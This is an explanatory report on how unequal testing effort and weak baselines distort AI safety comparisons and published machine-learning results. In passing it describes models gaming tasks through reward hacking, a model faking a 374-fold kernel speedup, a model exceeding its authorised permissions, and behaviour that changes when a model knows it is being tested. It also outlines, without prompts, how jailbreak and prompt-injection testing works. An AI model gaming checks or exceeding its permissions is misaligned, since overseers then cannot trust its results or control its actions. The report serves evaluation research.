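# Weak baselines and unequal elicitation in AI labs' safety comparisons

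## What a safety comparison between AI models involves

Companies that build large AI models publish test results about how dangerous those models are. Most of these results appear in a system card, a long document the company releases with each new model. Many of the results are comparisons, such as that the new model resists attack better than the last one or has less of some dangerous skill than another model.

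Suppose a lab gives two testers identical copies of one model and the same hundred hacking exercises. One tester pastes each exercise into a chat window, takes the first answer, and counts 20 solved. The other spends two weeks improving the instructions, gives the model a command line, allows ten attempts at each exercise, and counts 60 solved. The second copy appears three times as good at hacking, but the whole 40-point gap comes from the testing. If the lab had labelled the copies "new model" and "old model", a reader who saw only the two scores could not have discovered this. Readers of any published safety comparison therefore need to know how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the effort spent testing each one.

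### Baselines, tuning and comparators

This problem is older than safety testing. Researchers who propose a new machine-learning method compare it with an existing one, the baseline, to show that it is better. Both methods have settings that researchers must choose beforehand, such as the size of the network, the length of training, or how large a correction the program makes after each error. Tuning means trying many combinations of these settings and keeping the one that works best. If a researcher tunes a new method for a month but runs the old one on its default settings, the baseline is weak, and some of the new method's lead may come from the tuning. Several reported advances in the field have disappeared once somebody tuned the older methods properly.

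In a safety claim, the comparator serves as the baseline. It may be a rival's model, an earlier model from the same lab, or people working without the model. Labs do not always test the comparator themselves. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. Two numbers in the same row of a table can therefore come from testers with different methods. A lab's comparisons with its own earlier models have a similar weakness. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that readers should generally not compare its safety scores with those in older cards, because policies, graders and test sets have changed.

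### What the testers measure

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model can do. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks, gave OpenAI's model the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses. The model scored about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio also gave the model tasks to complete by itself, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers alone, and had its virologists question the model by hand.

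Some tests measure what people can do with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such exercise, in which 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The baseline is people working without the model, but participants who had the model were guessing how they would have done without it.

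Resistance to misuse means how hard it is to make a model break its rules. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, and the model follows them when it reads the material during an ordinary task. Testers run many such attacks, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether each one succeeded. The attack success rate is the share judged successful. OpenAI uses two kinds of jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra. The static kind uses the same fixed list of prompts for every model. In the adaptive kind, the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns.

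An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, when it operated a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed in all 200 attempts.

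The success rate after many attempts cannot be calculated from the rate for a single attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for *p* = 0.178 passes 98% by the twentieth attempt. The measured rate was still below 80% after two hundred, presumably because attacks succeed right away in some scenarios and keep failing in others however often the attacker tries. OpenAI's adaptive test sets a budget of *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them.

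Finally, testers measure misbehaviour that nobody asked for, such as exceeding the permissions a user gave or lying about whether a task is finished. A model may be very capable of misbehaving in some way but hardly ever do it, so testers create opportunities to misbehave and count how often the model takes them. This rate is called the model's propensity. Testers also look at ordinary work. In an OpenAI simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such counts depend on which situations the testers thought of, and on whether the model recognises that it is being tested, since it may then behave differently.

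### Elicitation, harness and budget

A trained model does not show everything it can do in response to a plain question, so testers use elicitation to draw out the rest. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to plan or to split up a task, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. Testers can also train the model further. According to AISI, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with the best credible effort, and a tester who stops early will underestimate the danger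 by that amount.

Much of this work goes into the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, retries and a loop in which to act. OpenAI gives an example from its own hacking tests in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). GPT-5.5 did better on long tasks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant context as the interaction grows, so a tester whose harness lacked it would have measured weaker performance.

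The budget limits the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), attempts, time or money a model may use on a task. OpenAI cites AISI's tests on simulated computer networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the highest budget AISI tried. In that case, each score is only a lower bound on the model's capability, so a capability curve, which plots score against budget, is more informative than any single score.

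Elicitation also matters in safeguard tests, where the result depends on the strength of the attack. When AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, one attack pattern that works across many forbidden requests. They then used a coding agent to build a custom harness that carried the pattern from turn to turn. A test with simpler prompts could have shown, at most, that the model resists those prompts.

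Checking results more carefully can also lower a score. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploited a shortcut in the task or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

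In the invented case, the two testers used different prompts, harnesses and numbers of attempts. This is an example of elicitation asymmetry, in which the things being compared are elicited unequally, so part of the measured difference comes from how each was tested.

### Testing before and after safeguards

Which version of the model the tester receives can also change a result completely. Labs train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that monitor the conversation and can block it. For testing, a lab may keep a "helpful-only" version without these protections.

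Testing a model before safeguards are added shows how much harm it could help with if the safeguards failed, or if someone stole the model and removed them. Testing it afterwards shows what a user of the product can get. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed the difference in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, using models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with chemistry questions mild enough that the safety filters didn't block them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% correctly, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with fewer than 15%. With only the compliance results, o1 and Claude would look equally safe, although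 o1 could give more help if its safeguards broke. The knowledge test alone would also miss how much more often GPT-4o complied than o1. In the fuller paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), the team found that companies rarely tested models both before and after adding safeguards.

SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of its tests shows what can be learned from each. The test measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

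| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Safeguards within the model | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Railfree" | off | off | 0% |
| Early version, classifiers off | on | off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, classifiers off | on | off | 100% |
| Production versions | on | on | 100% |

The railfree version scored 69.8% on the task, which indicates what the model can do. The production versions refused everything, so users would not have received that help. Neither result would have shown that in the early version the model's own refusals had almost stopped working and the classifiers were blocking nearly everything. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the fault.

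Refusals can also distort a capability score, because a model that declines to answer looks like one that does not know the answer. SecureBio corrects for this by leaving refused questions out of its exam scores. Another remedy is to switch off the safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls this standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted organisations, have identical weights (the numbers that training produces) but different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that they score 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because Fable's hacking safeguards interfere with tasks that involve no hacking. The labels need some care because Anthropic's system card describes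 Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one part and none in another, and also includes results for a separate helpful-only variant of Mythos.

### Four claims that labs make

A lab may claim that its model is less capable of harm than another model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a helpful-only variant was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign. This is a claim about capability before safeguards, and it holds only if the testers elicited both models' capabilities equally well.

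A lab may instead concede that its model can give some dangerous help but claim that this help adds little to existing danger. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. In 2026 a researcher produced outputs that were supposed to show Claude Fable 5 giving forbidden assistance. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources and gave "no meaningful uplift for real-world harm". The comparison here is with a person who has those public sources but no model.

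Labs also claim that a model is harder to attack. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's jailbreak tests ran without the product's safeguards, so the figures measure the model's own resistance.

Finally, a lab may claim that its model behaves better. For the same launch, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Testers have fewer agreed methods for this kind of claim than for the others. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators sets out which harnesses suit tests of capability and which suit tests of safeguards, but a footnote leaves open how to evaluate propensity, partly because a harness that lets a model work for longer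 may also change the kinds of misbehaviour that appear.

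## Machine-learning advances that vanished when older methods were retuned

Safety tests of language models are only a few years old, but researchers have been finding unfair comparisons in other parts of machine learning since at least 2009. They usually recheck a published comparison by tuning the older method as carefully as the newer one and measuring again.

These rechecks have exposed two faults. Sometimes the original researchers chose a sensible baseline but ran it badly, with poor settings or a software bug. Sometimes they ran the baseline properly but left out a stronger existing method. Better tuning fixes only the first fault. The cases up to about 2020 are now mostly of historical interest, because other methods have since replaced many of those in dispute, but the faults still appear in papers from 2025 and 2026.

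### Search engines

Information retrieval is the study of how to rank documents for a query. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Lin argued that researchers were crediting neural networks with gains that careful tuning of much older methods would match. Lin recounts that Armstrong and colleagues had already raised this problem in 2009. They surveyed ten years of papers and found no evidence that ranking had improved over the decade, although individual papers kept reporting improvements. They largely blamed weak baselines.

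Lin ran the recheck on Robust04, a collection of news articles with 250 queries and human judgements of which articles are relevant to each. The main older method was BM25, a formula that scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, with adjustments for rare words and long documents. Lin tuned BM25's two settings by trying every combination on a grid of several hundred. Lin then added RM3, which runs a first search, picks out typical words from the top results, and searches again with those words included. Lin compared the results with those of two recent neural-network papers, which Lin left anonymous. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

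| | Best older method, as the paper ran it | Paper's best neural model | Lin's tuned BM25 with RM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 0.2865 | 0.2971 | 0.2973 |
| Paper 2 | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.2991 |

Paper 1 tuned its simplest baseline well, and Lin's own run of that baseline scored within 0.0003 of the paper's result. Its weaker baseline was RM3, which it built on a slightly worse ranking formula than BM25. Against Lin's version of RM3, the neural model no longer led on average precision, though it kept a small lead in the share of relevant documents among the first 20 results (0.395 against 0.387). Paper 2 got 0.238 from plain BM25, where Lin got 0.253, and did not compare its models with RM3. Its models did improve on earlier neural models, which was the paper's main aim.

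Lin cautioned that two chosen papers cannot show how common the problem is. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, therefore collected the published results on Robust04 and looked for a trend. They found no improvement over time, and the best results were about ten years old. They also added five neural models to Lin's tuned baseline, and one improved it significantly.

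At the end of 2019 Lin published a recantation, because ranking models built on BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large body of text, did beat the tuned baselines. Lin had been right about the models of 2018, but their performance was a poor guide to how well neural networks would do a year later.

### Text prediction, image generation and image matching

Around the same time, other researchers rechecked published results by giving every method the same search for good settings. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, a 1990s network design that reads text one word at a time, with newer designs that had reported better results at predicting the next word. When all of them went through the same large automated search, the ordinary LSTM beat the newer designs on two standard text collections. It had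 looked worse in earlier comparisons because it was poorly tuned. The transformer has since replaced the LSTM in nearly all large language models, and its advantage over the LSTM has held up.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) asked the same question about image generators in *Are GANs Created Equal?* A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of one network that makes images and another that is trained to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many variants since the original 2014 paper. With enough searching over settings and enough restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and the team found no evidence that any of them consistently beat a version described in the 2014 paper. Because almost any variant could outscore a rival whose settings had been searched less, the team recommended comparing the scores that methods reach at a fixed computing budget.

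Metric learning trains a network to place pictures of the same thing close together, so that a computer can match them. Over about four years, papers had reported that new methods more than doubled the accuracy of old ones. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that the newer methods often ran on larger or better networks, and that some researchers had used the test images to choose their settings. When the team gave all the methods the same network and chose the settings without using the test images, the newer methods were at best slightly ahead. Tuning explained only part of the reported progress, because much of it had come from better networks, which would have helped the old methods just as much.

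### Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what a person will like from what that person and others have liked before. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. After the team tuned simpler methods, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked, these often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

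Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) show in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* how a wrong figure for an old method went uncorrected. Their test was MovieLens 10M, a public set of ten million film ratings. Researchers hide a tenth of the ratings, predict them from the rest, and report a typical prediction error in rating points. The old method, matrix factorization, gives each user and each film a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Between 2013 and 2017, new methods brought the best published error down from 0.7815 to 0.7634. The published error for a Bayesian version of matrix factorization was 0.8197, which made it look obsolete. That figure came from researchers who had run the Bayesian version as a baseline for their own method.

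Rendle and colleagues reran the Bayesian version and got an error of 0.7633. The old method had improved by 0.056 with no change to the idea behind it, although its lead of 0.0001 over the best new method is meaningless. The team then added information about when people gave their ratings and which films they had watched, using techniques known for almost a decade, and the error fell to 0.7485. This further gain was about as large as several years of published progress on this benchmark.

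The researchers had followed the usual rules. The data were public, the test was simple, and many papers reported standard deviations small enough to make their leads statistically significant. But as Rendle and colleagues point out, a standard deviation measures only how much results vary within one set-up, so a poor set-up can still produce a small one. Searching over settings doesn't always help, because an inexperienced user may search the wrong range or miss a step, such as centring the data, that experts take but don't think to mention.

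Rendle and colleagues contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a public contest from 2006 to 2009 to cut the error of the company's own recommender by 10%. Contestants benefited from any reduction in error, even with an old method, so many of them worked on plain matrix factorization. As they learned to run it better, its error on one of the contest's hidden test sets fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. The best overall entry took a year to improve by less, from 0.8712 to 0.8616. The methods that did best in the contest also did best in the researchers' own tests on MovieLens.

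Rendle and colleagues tuned the old methods but took the new methods' scores from the original papers, and they acknowledge that the new methods might also improve with more tuning. Their recheck therefore shows that the published figures had not established that the new methods were better, but it does not show that they are worse.

### Pruning and fluid equations

In some fields, the main problem was the choice of comparison. Pruning makes a trained network smaller by removing connections that contribute little. In *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers, with results on 49 datasets and 132 network designs. The results overlapped so little that the reviewers could not tell which methods were best or how far the field had advanced. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare with any earlier pruning method, an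 omission that retuning cannot fix. The results did consistently show that pruning can remove many connections with little loss of accuracy, and that choosing them sensibly usually works better than removing them at random.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024) surveyed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*. Engineers already solve these equations with numerical methods, which run faster but less accurately when they divide space and time more coarsely. A fair comparison therefore has to hold either accuracy or running time equal, and use a numerical method that is efficient for the problem. Otherwise, a network that gives a rough answer in a second can look impressive beside a solver that takes an hour to give a needlessly precise one, even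 if the solver could also have given a rough answer in a second. Of 76 papers claiming to beat a standard method, 60 broke at least one of these conditions. The other 16 met both, so the survey doesn't rule out that machine learning can help with fluids.

### Graph learning in 2026

Graph learning deals with data in which the links between items matter, such as atoms in a molecule or papers that cite one another. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. For each result, it checked whether another paper had already reported a better score for the same method on the same dataset. In 67.1% of the papers it analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a score already on record when the paper came out.

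Ritzert measured how far the weaker score fell short of the better recorded one, as a share of the gap between the weaker score and the best score any method had reached on that dataset. In 38.5% of cases, using the better recorded score closed at least half of that gap, so a reader of the original table would have thought the older method much further behind than it was.

The 67.1%, however, includes every paper with at least one weak result, so a paper with a long table can qualify through a single entry, even one that had no bearing on its main claim. On Actor, the dataset with the worst record, 29.6% of individual results fell short. Ritzert acknowledges that the program may also have merged results from incompatible tests. When neither of two papers gave a standard deviation, any difference between their scores counted as significant. The best recorded score for a popular method is also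 the highest of many attempts, so some of its advantage will be luck. Weak baselines are still a problem, but the figure doesn't show how many claimed advances were false, because nobody has rerun all those papers' comparisons with better baselines.

Ritzert also found a problem that tuning can't fix. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a simple network that processes each item separately, without using the links between items. On a small dataset named Cornell, the best MLP result from any date, including after a paper's publication, beat every other kind of method in 57.3% of the papers that used the dataset. If a network that doesn't use the links does best, the dataset is a poor test of progress in using them. Datasets of this type were still gaining users in 2025. Weak results were less common on a benchmark suite with a public, hand-maintained leaderboard, where authors can look up what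 a baseline should score.

### Programs for graphics chips

Language models now write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. Testers score a kernel by how much faster it runs than existing code, so a slow baseline inflates the score. In an experiment reported in *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote a kernel for a common step in neural networks. The best version ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the baseline that Chen considers honest. The kernel was the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the choice of baseline. A twofold speedup is still useful on the machine where Chen measured it, but on an Apple laptop chip, a winning version of the same step ran slower than that machine's own baseline.

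Chen cites a result from the Japanese company Sakana AI as the public example of the same failure. The company's average speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times, which Chen attributes to cleaning out reward hacking. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by Sakana AI's own researchers, gives a different account. The researchers ran their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark in which a model must beat PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. They then removed the tasks they judged flawed and averaged the rest, without tuning a baseline or rerunning the flawed tasks.

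Lange and colleagues discarded almost ninety of the 200 tasks, mostly because a language model had judged the PyTorch reference code inefficient. One of these tasks is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. This can be done by scaling each row by one number. The reference code did not use that shortcut, and a kernel that did ran 51 times as fast. Other discarded tasks had outputs so close to zero that wrong answers could pass as correct. Poor baselines therefore explain a good part of the 3.13 speedup, but the 1.49 is an average over a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show what the system would have scored on all 200 with decent reference code. On their own stricter benchmark, they still found speedups of up to 2.5 times.

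In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) corrected KernelBench's PyTorch baseline. Recent Nvidia chips have special circuits that multiply matrices much faster but slightly less precisely, and PyTorch can be set to use them with one line of code. The standard KernelBench procedure left that line out, so a model's kernel could beat the baseline just by using circuits that any practitioner could have switched on. The team added the line and also tested each kernel on inputs the model had not seen. With both changes, the average speedup for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, which means its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch.

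The team also measured the two corrections separately. On tasks that chain several operations together, the fair baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's score from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests lowered it by only another 0.03. The extra tests mattered more on single operations, where they lowered the score from 1.37 to 1.17 before the fair baseline lowered it to 0.90. The standard test inputs for one task, replacing negative numbers with zero, contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and scored a 374-fold speedup. The extra tests caught this fault, which tuning PyTorch harder would not have exposed.

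After both corrections, GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. In a number format for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, it averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the chained operations, so it can speed up code that was already running properly. Zhang and colleagues' setup also held back both sides somewhat. They left PyTorch's optimising compiler off, which made the baseline easier to beat. But the models had only five tries at each kernel and couldn't run the code and fix it, and a model working in a loop with feedback would probably do better.

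### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers improve language models at mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The baseline in such a study is the same model before this training. In spring 2025, several widely shared papers reported large gains from surprisingly little, such as training on a single example or rewarding answers at random. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven of them in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They compared each paper's baseline score with the model developer's figures or independent tests, and most of the papers' scores were far too low. In several papers, the model scored lower after training than others had measured it before training.

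The paper *Spurious Rewards* gives the clearest numbers. It reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards, from a starting score of about 49%. Independent testers had measured 64.3% for the same untrained model. If 64.3% is the right starting point, random rewards gained about 6 points and correct rewards about 14. However, that calculation mixes two test procedures, and a better procedure might have raised the trained model's score as well. The authors had not released the trained models, so Chandak and colleagues could not use the same procedure before and after training. Their check shows that the evidence for these gains was inadequate, but not that the gains were zero.

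The untrained model probably scored low because its prompt was unsuitable, it had too little room to finish its answer, or it wrote the right answer in a form the grading program could not read. Training then taught the model to cope with the test's format, and this looked like better reasoning. Chandak and colleagues note that a tester could have got the same improvement from better prompts and settings, without training. In this report's terms, the training made up for poor elicitation of the untrained model.

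The independent figure came from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested a range of openly available models, with and without the new training, on the same software and hardware. They chose sampling settings for each model separately and used its proper prompt format. They also repeated the tests, running the smallest ones ten times. One popular test, the 2024 edition of the American mathematics competition AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds over 3 percentage points. Changing only the random seed, which governs the chance element in a model's answers, could shift scores by up to 15 points.

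Many of the gains disappeared in the retest. Open-RS's developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15% over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When retested, the three Open-RS models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on the 2024 competition, against 28.7% for the original, a difference well within the noise. Some other models improved on the 2024 problems but much less on those from 2025, which suggests that their developers had fitted them to the older test.

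Other gains held up. DeepScaleR, trained from the same DeepSeek model, reached 37.0% on the 2024 competition and raised the score on the 2025 one from 22.3% to 30.3%. Reinforcement learning also clearly helped models not yet trained in reasoning. One such method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 500 problems from 64.3% to 79.4%, although the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, produced solid gains throughout. All of these were small open models with up to about seven billion parameters, so the results don't show what large labs achieve with reinforcement learning on far bigger ones.

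A year later, supervised fine-tuning turned out to be the weak baseline. Reasoning models are usually fine-tuned on worked solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning. A series of papers proposed mixing the two, and reported better results than the standard order. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the difference to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training program. To save memory, such programs split each batch of examples into pieces, compute a correction to the model from each piece, and apply the total. In one common configuration, DeepSpeed applied the correction from the first piece and silently dropped the others. The bug weakened only the baseline, because the mixed methods ran on different software that didn't have it.

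Fixing the bug raised the fine-tuned model's average from 48.3 to 53.4. Fixing a smaller bug, in how the software averaged errors, raised it to 54.0, close to the 53.8 from separate software. With both bugs fixed, the standard recipe of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the mixed methods. The SRFT paper had also fine-tuned its baseline with a learning rate a tenth of what others used and batches twice as large. More usual settings cut SRFT's lead over fine-tuning alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

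SRFT kept one advantage, the best average on tests outside mathematics (62.5 against 59.9). The recheck itself also shows signs of unequal treatment. Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of the five mixed methods, once each, and one of them, LUFFY, averaged 46.3, compared with the 50.1 its inventors had reported. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the standard recipe won by 22 points, but the earlier papers had used a simplified prompt for Llama and the new team used a fuller one. The corrected recipe also beats the inventors' own figures, so its lead in mathematics is probably real, though the size of that lead is less certain.

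### Labs' own capability charts

Most of the researchers in these cases had no product to sell. Companies launching a model also publish charts comparing it with its rivals, and some of those charts compare models that were run with different settings.

In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini worked through each question 32 times and gave its most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. GPT-4 answered each question once, after seeing five sample questions. Google's technical report gave scores for both models under both procedures.

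| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 attempts with reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 scored higher when each model gave one answer, and Gemini Ultra scored higher when each made 32 attempts. The headline compared Gemini's 32-attempt score with GPT-4's one-answer score, which widened Gemini's lead from 2.7 points to 3.6 and obscured the fact that the ranking depended on the procedure. Gemini's gain from the extra attempts was real, and Google did disclose the other figures.

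Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. The company's chart for the 2025 AIME, a math exam, showed Grok 3 above o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. Grok's highest score came from taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts, while o3-mini-high's score came from single attempts. The chart had no 64-attempt score for o3-mini-high, so readers could not compare the models on that basis. On single attempts, both Grok 3 and its smaller version scored below o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected in public. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's models with one another.

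## Why unequal effort creates false differences, and whom they favour

When a researcher tries many settings and reports the best result, the score depends partly on the number of tries. An equally good method run only once will usually look worse. Probability theory gives the expected size of this false advantage.

### The best of many tries

Suppose each try tests one setting, and the scores are independent draws from the same distribution. The expected best of *n* tries is the highest score among them, averaged over many searches of *n* tries each. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one try scores *x* or less, the chance that all *n* tries do is *F*(*x*)^*n*. One try has a 50% chance of scoring in the lower half of the distribution, but the chance that ten tries all do is less than one in a thousand.

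When scores follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, no simple formula gives the expected best score, but a computer can calculate it numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results in standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying them by a test's standard deviation converts them into points. The last column here does this for a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Tries | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best, in points above the mean |
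|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 5.5 |

If a researcher reports the best of 50 tries for a new method but runs the old one only once, two equally good methods will therefore appear 4.5 points apart on average. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) supports this with a separate calculation, which puts the expected distance between the best and worst of 50 tries at 4.498 standard deviations. By symmetry, the best try is expected to be half that distance, 2.249 standard deviations, above the mean.

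Most of the false lead comes from the first few tries. Giving the old method ten tries instead of one would cut the lead from 4.5 points to 1.4, whereas raising the new method's tries from 50 to 100 would add only half a point. Budgets therefore don't have to match exactly, but a baseline that got almost no tuning is a serious problem. Real searches differ from this example because scores cannot pass 100%, and because a skilled researcher uses each result to choose the next setting, so the tries are not independent.

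### Luck in the winning score

How much of the 4.5-point lead remains on a fresh test depends on why the scores varied. If some settings really work better than others, the winning setting keeps its lead, and the old method could have gained as much from the same search. If the scores varied only by chance, such as from the random seed or the choice of test questions, the winner falls back to the mean. Usually both causes are present. If real differences between settings account for half the variance, the winner of 50 tries will score about 2.25 points above the mean on a fresh test, down from 4.5 on the original.

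Picking the highest of several noisy scores means picking partly for luck, so the winner tends to score lower when tested again. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) considers models that all have the same true average. The leading model's expected score is never below that average, and any excess comes from the selection.

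Developers of language models face the same problem when they search for a good prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that are often confused when only a single score is published. The first is which prompt did best on the questions used in the search. The second is how well a developer would do on new questions after running the search with a given budget and using the resulting prompt. The paper's method answers a version of the second question. It freezes a shortlist of candidate prompts and repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. In tests with eleven openly available models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the paper found that reporting the winner's own score could be too optimistic and could change whether a tuned prompt appeared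 to beat the default.

Fresh test questions remove the luck, but they don't make a comparison fair. A new method with a well-chosen setting will still beat an equally good old method with a poorly chosen one, however many fresh questions are used.

### How the winner can change with the budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers publish the expected best score for every number of tries up to the number they made. They named this quantity expected validation performance, after the validation data that researchers set aside for choosing settings. It needs no extra experiments, because the researchers already have the scores from their search. If *V* is the score of one try, and *P* is the share of the recorded tries that meet a condition, the estimate for *n* tries is the sum, over all recorded scores *v*, of

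*v* × [*P*(*V* ≤ *v*)^*n* − *P*(*V* < *v*)^*n*].

The bracket is the chance that *v* is the highest of *n* scores. For example, if the three recorded scores are 70, 72 and 77, the estimate for one try is their mean, 73. Two tries have nine possible ordered pairs, counting those that repeat a score. The higher score is 77 in five of them, 72 in three and 70 in one, so the estimate for two tries is 74.6.

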